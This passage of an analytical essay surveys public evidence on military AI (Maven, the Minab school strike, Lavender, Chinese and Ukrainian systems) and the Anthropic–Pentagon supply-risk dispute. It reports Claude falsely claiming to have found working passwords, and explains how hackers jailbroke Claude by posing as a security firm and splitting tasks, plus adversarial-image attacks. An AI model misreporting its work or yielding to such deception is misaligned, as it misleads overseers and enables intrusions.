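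Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is far from enough to show that Maven caused the rise. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

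### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. In February, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the forces had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation through the company's partnership with Palantir. Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the raid, not just to prepare for it. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and the Pentagon did not confirm the reports.

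More than one outlet reported that Claude was used, but none established what it did. It might have translated intercepted calls, summarised reports on Maduro's guards, or helped to choose a route for the helicopters, and these uses would raise very different concerns. CSIS added only that the military used Claude through "an unspecified Palantir system".

The use of AI is better documented in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Officials have confirmed on the record that the military used it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a "variety of advanced AI tools" were helping leaders to "cut through the noise" (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April that the advantages of AI extended to "targeting cycles" (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In September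 Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Public accounts of Claude's role come from unnamed sources, who describe it differently. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post reported in early March that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These descriptions could both be true, since a ranked list of points of interest with coordinates is very close to a target list.

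According to CSIS, language models let Maven users question the system in ordinary English, upload documents for analysis and build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven official told Manson that the models could also go through thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. An anonymous official claimed that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, but neither figure comes with a published measurement.

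The campaign had limits other than speed. In July, with the war still going on, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued to Newsweek that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with progress towards winning.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. This is the most closely studied strike involving Maven, and journalists have reconstructed it by relying largely on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg's account, which is the fullest.

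American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 builders had apparently walled the school off from the base beside it, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In preparing for the war, staff fed the site into Maven with many other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

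The original error was therefore in an old record that Maven processed, not in how the software identified the building. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people, noting that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

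Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. Officials said some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily because they expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. Maven had cut the work of assembling target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the error. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

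In a third account, CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which were built into the Pentagon's "target-development platform" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If that platform was Maven, this is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's sources, who say users wrongly expected Maven to give such warnings. But the platform may have been different software, or the alerts may have been about the age of records in general rather than this record. Only the unreleased investigation is likely to settle the matter.

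The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to fix wrong records there.

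In another case from the same war, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to assess the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN report cited in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but officials found the error shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The published summaries do not identify the chatbot or the network it ran on. If the report is right, a chatbot used only for decision support nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

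### New suppliers on the classified networks

Until 2026 Anthropic was the only supplier of a frontier language model for Maven. In February, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In May the Pentagon announced its agreements with seven companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7. It added Oracle a few hours later, so some articles report seven companies and others eight (Breaking Defense).

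The eight companies do different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok, sell frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run clouds, and NVIDIA designs chips. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet publicly released a model when Senator Warren asked in July why the Pentagon had chosen it. The agreements are documented in official text, but outsiders do not know which models are running on which networks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai nonetheless think the Pentagon is moving from separate AI projects to a permanent, upgradable system that connects frontier models, cloud computing and operational data.

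Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the official responsible, said on the record on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent). He also said Maven's users found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude, but gave no test results.

The switch makes the Iran campaign harder to study. Maven now uses a different language model from the one it used when the war began, so testing the current system would reveal little about how the old one behaved in February. An investigator would need the weights of that version of Claude, the prompts staff gave it and the documents the search software retrieved. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has kept all of these.

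Mazol said in September that the Pentagon cannot train a model on a classified dataset in a commercial data centre, and that a lack of secure computing is one of its biggest challenges. The Pentagon was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. The shortage suggests that any training on secret data had so far been fairly small in scale, though fine-tuning needs much less computing than Mazol appeared to have in mind.

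### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform and most of its documented uses are office work, though people often cite its user figures as evidence of AI in warfare. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than 3 million. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, and all three are approved for Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials describe the new ChatGPT service as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling in travel forms.

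Many people have tried the platform, but by May the average user had not used it much. The War Department counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. Even 99 million prompts would be about 76 per user, or one every two days. Most operational uses of AI take place on other networks, and the Pentagon publishes no comparable count for them.

### Israel

In November 2023 the Israeli army published an account of a "target factory" that used a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to recommend targets quickly. The Gospel mainly marks buildings as targets. The army wrote that it wanted the system's recommendations to match the identifications made by a person. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of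 May 2021. The army has not published an error rate for the system.

Lavender marks people, and the evidence for it is weaker. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By their account, it learned from data about known members, looked for similar features in everyone else, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

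According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's identifications by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then allowed units to use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If we take these figures at face value, reviewing the whole list would have taken

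37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or about five weeks of work for one person. An error rate of 10% would mean some 3,700 people wrongly marked. The calculation is only an illustration, since the list changed over time and not everyone on it was attacked. A 10% error rate is also meaningful only if those who did the checking knew who was really a militant.

The army denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The reply confirms that something called Lavender exists, but not what it calculates. A database that combines many sources into a score could fit both the army's description and Abraham's. Six sources who agree on many details are hard to dismiss, but neither the software nor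 the sample has been published, and Abraham's account mostly covers the first months of the war.

Unit 8200 trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former officer, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that the team had tried to collect all the Arabic text the state had ever held. The Guardian's unnamed sources expected the model to answer questions about people under surveillance. The army declined to discuss the model with the Guardian and said only that it uses various intelligence methods against hostile organisations.

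The Associated Press reported in February 2025, from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen almost 200-fold within months of the Hamas attack of October 2023. Microsoft confirmed in May that it supplied AI services to Israel's defence ministry. It said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In September, the company cut off some services to a unit of the ministry after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

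### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices of many of its purchases. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies and their institutes still won the most work. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms had been founded since 2010.

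Published procurement notices are strong evidence of what the PLA buys and from whom, because they are official texts that the army and its suppliers had little reason to invent. They are much weaker evidence of how Chinese forces use AI, since a notice might name an "intelligent decision-making system" without any detail on how well it works or whether a unit ever used it. The most sensitive contracts are presumably unpublished, which would leave routine purchases overrepresented in the sample.

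The best evidence about particular civilian models concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Qwen, from its rival Alibaba. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. These self-reported times don't measure the quality of the assessments.

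An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. This figure may differ from the count of a dozen because the two cover different organisations and documents. Neither measures how many systems have been deployed. It is reasonable to infer that Chinese military organisations have been adapting open-weight models for several years, because the models are free and the tenders call for them. Nobody outside China has shown publicly that one of these models helped to choose a target or was used in a military operation.

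### Russia, Ukraine and NATO

The best-documented military AI in Russia and Ukraine is in drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have added software that can follow a target for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen and the drone steers itself into it. In a 2025 study of Ukraine's drones for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that this software could raise the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

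Letting the software find the target is harder. A developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because soldiers camouflage them. Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers software detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras, but the number of false alarms is not public.

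The best evidence about Russia also comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 its military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself, using a small computer with an American NVIDIA chip. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy there, told ABC News in 2026 that Russia had used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Wreckage can show that a drone carried the hardware to choose its own targets, but it can rarely show whether the software or a pilot chose the target in a given attack.

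The same difficulty would apply to an American autonomous weapon. Allen explained that Pentagon policy allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and puts them through extra review. American officials told ABC News that by early May the Army had deployed almost 10,000 AI-enabled drones, of a type already widely used in Ukraine, in the war against Iran. The officials did not say which functions the drones carry out without a person. President Trump told Time in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, but this statement of intent does not describe how the drones work.

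Most of what is publicly known about military AI in NATO comes from official announcements. In April 2025 the alliance announced that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command. In July 2025 the British Army presented Asgard, a network for finding and striking targets, which its troops had tried out in Estonia. These announcements show that the alliance and its members want systems like the American ones, but not that NATO has used Maven to direct a strike.

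### Cyber operations

States rarely admit to cyberattacks, and victims can seldom tell whether an attacker used AI. The most detailed case became public because the hackers used a commercial service. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm, and broke the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, such as approving the theft of data. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude hampered the operation by claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

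China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Anthropic's logs are good evidence of what the model did, but the link to the Chinese state is an inference, and the company did not publish enough for outsiders to check it. Anthropic noticed the campaign only because it could see how its customers were using Claude. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine.

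Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a cruder example in July 2025. Malicious software sent to Ukrainian officials used Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, through a public website to write commands for collecting files. The team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Investigators could read the prompts because the hackers had left them in the program.

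Almost nothing is publicly known about the use of AI in American cyber operations. After Maduro's capture, President Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had taken part, but neither mentioned AI. The only other public information is the reports of the National Security Agency's experiments with Mythos. No public evidence shows that the agency has used it to break into a foreign network.

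### The record by system

| System or use | Reported function | Grade of evidence | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US) | Combines intelligence, labels possible targets, ranks weapons for a strike | Official text and on-record statements; unnamed sources on Minab | Time spent reviewing each target; current accuracy |
| Claude in the capture of Maduro | Not established | Unnamed sources | What it did |
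| Claude in the Iran strikes | Identified points of interest; perhaps ranked targets | Unnamed sources; AI use in general is on record | How many strikes it influenced |
| Models under the May 2026 agreements (US) | Data analysis and help with decisions on classified networks | Official text | Contract terms; which models run where |
| GenAI.mil (US, unclassified) | Mostly office work | Official text | Effect on the work |
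| Gospel (Israel) | Recommends buildings as targets | Official text and on-record statements | Error rate |
| Lavender (Israel) | Scores people as suspected militants | Unnamed sources; the army confirms only a database | How scores led to strikes; whether it is still in use |
| Unit 8200's language model (Israel) | Answers questions about intercepted communications | On-record statement and unnamed sources | Whether it entered service |
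| DeepSeek and other civilian models (China) | Planning, driving vehicles, analysis | Official text for purchases; inference for use | Whether any model has served in operations |
| V2U drone (Russia) | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian official text, based on wreckage | How often it attacks without a pilot |
| Drone guidance and Avengers (Ukraine) | Follows a chosen target; detects equipment in video | Official text and on-record statements | False alarms; independent hit rates |
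| Maven for NATO | As the American version | Official text | Whether it has supported a real strike |
| Claude in espionage attributed to China | Carried out most steps of an intrusion | On-record company report; inference for the state's role | Who ordered it; use of models that leave no logs |
| American cyber operations | Finding weaknesses in networks | Unnamed sources for tests of Mythos | Whether AI has taken part in an attack |

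## The view that secrecy under the chain of command is necessary

Governments have long hidden how their best weapons work, and officials who defend secrecy about military AI mostly give the same reason, that an enemy who learns the details of a system can defeat it. Supporters add that the public doesn't need to see the details, because the people who use the system answer to commanders, who answer to an elected president.

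### What an enemy could do with the details

Take a program that labels vehicles in drone video, and write it as f(x, w) as before. An attacker wants to make a small change δ to the image x so that the program no longer recognises a tank. Someone who has the weights w can calculate how the program's error, ℓ, responds to each pixel, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error:

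δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; w)).

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓ ℓ lists how each pixel affects the error, and ε is the size of the shift. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known example, a picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the model classifies it as a gibbon with near certainty. An army cannot edit the pixels in its enemy's video, but it can paint patterns on its vehicles. If it had the weights of the enemy's model, it could first test thousands of patterns on a computer.

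An enemy can exploit other details without any mathematics. If it knows that a system alerts analysts when, say, 20 trucks gather at a depot, it can send 19. If it knows which images the developers trained the system on, it can look for camouflage or weather that those images don't include.

Cryptographers' argument against secrecy is weaker for target-recognition models than for ciphers. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule named after the nineteenth-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. Publishing such a cipher makes it stronger, because outsiders find its flaws, and if the key leaks, the owner can fix the problem by changing one short number. A target-recognition model has no key, so after a leak its owner has to train a new model or accept that the enemy can study the old one.

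Hiding a model's weights protects it only partly, though. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an online model for recognising handwritten digits without seeing its weights. They sent it a few thousand images, trained a substitute model on its outputs, and designed images to make the substitute misclassify them. The original model mislabelled 84% of these images. The attack depended on being able to query the model, which an enemy usually cannot do with a system on a classified network. But if that system is nearly a copy of a commercial model, the enemy can buy access to the commercial one. The argument from deception is therefore strong for models that a state has built or adapted in secret, and much weaker for a hosted model.

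Disclosure can also shorten a capability's useful life. In the Second World War the British found that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. They held the foil back for more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy it. German engineers had discovered the same technique and held it back for the same reason. The Royal Air Force first used the foil over Hamburg in July 1943, with great success, and German defences adapted within months. But agencies expect to replace their AI models often, and details of a model that the Pentagon retired two years ago may be of little use to an enemy. This argument therefore supports delaying disclosure more than it supports permanent secrecy.

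Supporters also argue that a state that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return. In his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump wrote that competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Rivals disclose some information, as the Chinese army's purchasing notices show, but Beijing is unlikely to publish error rates for its targeting software.

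### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, is the fullest public statement of the American government's position. The White House groups its policy there under four "pillars".

Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national-security staff quickly. Adaptation means customising commercial or open-source technology, or building systems internally, where an off-the-shelf product will not do. Assurance covers testing and control. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. Accountability means a ban on using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

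The assurance pillar contains the clause that matters most to suppliers, which bars any company or adversary from being able to block, alter, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. Agencies can enforce this ban "through contractual clauses or other means". A later clause requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

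Under the memorandum's accountability pillar, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. In context, this duty covers the obligations listed in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. A mistaken strike abroad falls under the law of war and military discipline. Like most such documents, the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person whom an agency had unlawfully watched could not sue under it.

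The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives the clearest version of the democratic part of the argument. It describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". On this account, voters are at the top of the chain and can remove the person who directs it. This works only if voters find out enough to judge, and critics attack the argument on this point.

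Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact uses. Trump rescinded the older memorandum "and associated guidance". His administration called it outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates.

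The public text of Memorandum 11 has no comparable list and does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump instead ordered a new governance policy, with reporting requirements, within 90 days. The policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate".

Trump also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days. Biden's memorandum had one too, so this secrecy is not new, but it limits what outsiders can conclude from the public text. The annex might contain strict prohibitions that Trump did not want rivals to read, or permissions that the public would dislike. The government could have issued it on time without outsiders knowing.

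### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main public rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that steers itself to a target someone has chosen is semi-autonomous.

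This directive sets the rule mentioned earlier, which allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The rule does not require a "human in the loop" for each attack, though people often think it does. A commander might meet it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a drone that then picks its own targets.

Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

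The directive leaves out most of the systems described so far. Maven recommends targets and a person selects them, so it is not an autonomous weapon under this definition. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, however autonomous they are.

In Memorandum 11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The new version was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can describe with confidence. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

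Before the deadline, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions because people arguing about "autonomous weapons" cannot agree on what the term means. Hegseth has meanwhile gone ahead with reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. He proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

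Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, a Secretary can loosen it without a vote in Congress. This mattered in the dispute with Anthropic because a contract that allows every lawful use also allows whatever a future version of the directive permits.

### The checks inside government

Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review every new weapon before troops use it. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. Software that ranks targets may not count as a weapon, in which case it doesn't get this review. Military lawyers also advise commanders on particular strikes, and they can object to a target whether a person or a program suggested it.

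Testing is supposed to catch failures that a lawyer could not see. In Memorandum 11, Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, and a test range if Congress funds it. Officials are to publish the methods only "where appropriate". An enemy who read the test plan would know which conditions the testers had left out.

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside agencies, and their staff can hold the clearances needed to read secret files. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must be told.

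The armed services and intelligence committees hear classified testimony and help to decide the budget. Of these checks, only the committees clearly meet the definition of accountability given earlier, because they are outside the chain of action and can impose consequences. Supporters see them as a reasonable compromise because elected representatives can learn what the public cannot. However, the committees may learn less than this view assumes.

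### Protecting the weights from theft

Another argument for secrecy is that rivals could steal companies' models. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in the essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a few months after OpenAI dismissed him. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and thought the leading laboratories were protecting their work no better than ordinary technology start-ups. He argued that China could therefore skip years of research by stealing the weights or learning the "algorithmic secrets", the ideas that make training more efficient. In his view, losing its lead this way would also leave the United States no time to slow down and make its models safe.

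Aschenbrenner's remedy resembled a nuclear weapons programme. Researchers would be strictly vetted and work in secure rooms, the computers would have no internet connection, and the government would be running the project by 2027 or 2028.

Computer security specialists share at least part of this worry. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model. They judged that companies could not yet withstand the most capable states and would probably need government help to do so. Trump adopted a mild form of the idea in Memorandum 11, which orders agencies to partner with willing companies to vet their staff, test their defences and protect their data centres. The memorandum also mentions "distillation", which means training a copycat model on another model's answers without access to its weights.

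The argument supports guarding a model's weights, but a state can do that without hiding much else. It could secure the weights and still publish the model's existence, its test results and the rules for using it.

Secrecy on the military side also does little for a model that a company sells to everyone. If the chance of theft is p at the company and q on the government's network, and the two are independent, the chance that someone steals the weights is

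1 − (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is never less than p. Even a perfect classified network, with q = 0, leaves the company's own risk untouched. The argument is much stronger for a model that exists only inside government, or that a company has decided not to release.

The case for secrecy is weaker for ideas than for model weights. Researchers change employers, and other people rediscover the same methods, as happened with British and American code-breakers' secrets. Strict compartments would slow the spread of ideas, but they would also slow research, because engineers would have trouble learning from colleagues in the next building. Aschenbrenner accepted that security has drawbacks but thought the alternative was worse. Whether he is right depends heavily on how much the United States gains from a lead of a few months and on how China would react to a secret programme.

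### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who may set limits on military AI. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language, so Anthropic was now refusing a term the department wanted from all its AI suppliers.

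Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance mainly on legal grounds, because he thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy from commercial brokers location data that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A person can study only a little of this data, but a model could assemble it into a profile of almost anyone.

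The private emails stayed polite, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But two episodes troubled the department. One was a December meeting at which, according to Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to one of the limits if officials called the company in real time to ask. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an official imagining a missile attack, it sounded like having to ask a company for permission to fight.

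In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

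Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

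Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth issued formal determinations on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

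Congress wrote these laws mainly to counter foreign sabotage, and Lawfare counted only one earlier publicly reported use of the powers. Anthropic warned that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed what it called a contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

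On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic fitted this description, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The ruling also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

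The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Good intentions made no difference because, in a line of the opinion that Bot Mutiny quotes, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

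Anthropic argued that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority responded that the Pentagon needs new versions, and Anthropic trains each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail.

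This is a real risk, but other suppliers' models carry it too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model the Pentagon has bought since, and OpenAI's refusals and classifiers could also stop a task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should require deception. She warned that any supplier who replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

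The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding because it was about the contract term. But Michael's memo justifying the designation supports the other reading. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and it is difficult to see how a newspaper interview could make a model more likely to fail.

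The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans remain blocked. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's debates points to narrower threats. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

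### Who should set the limits

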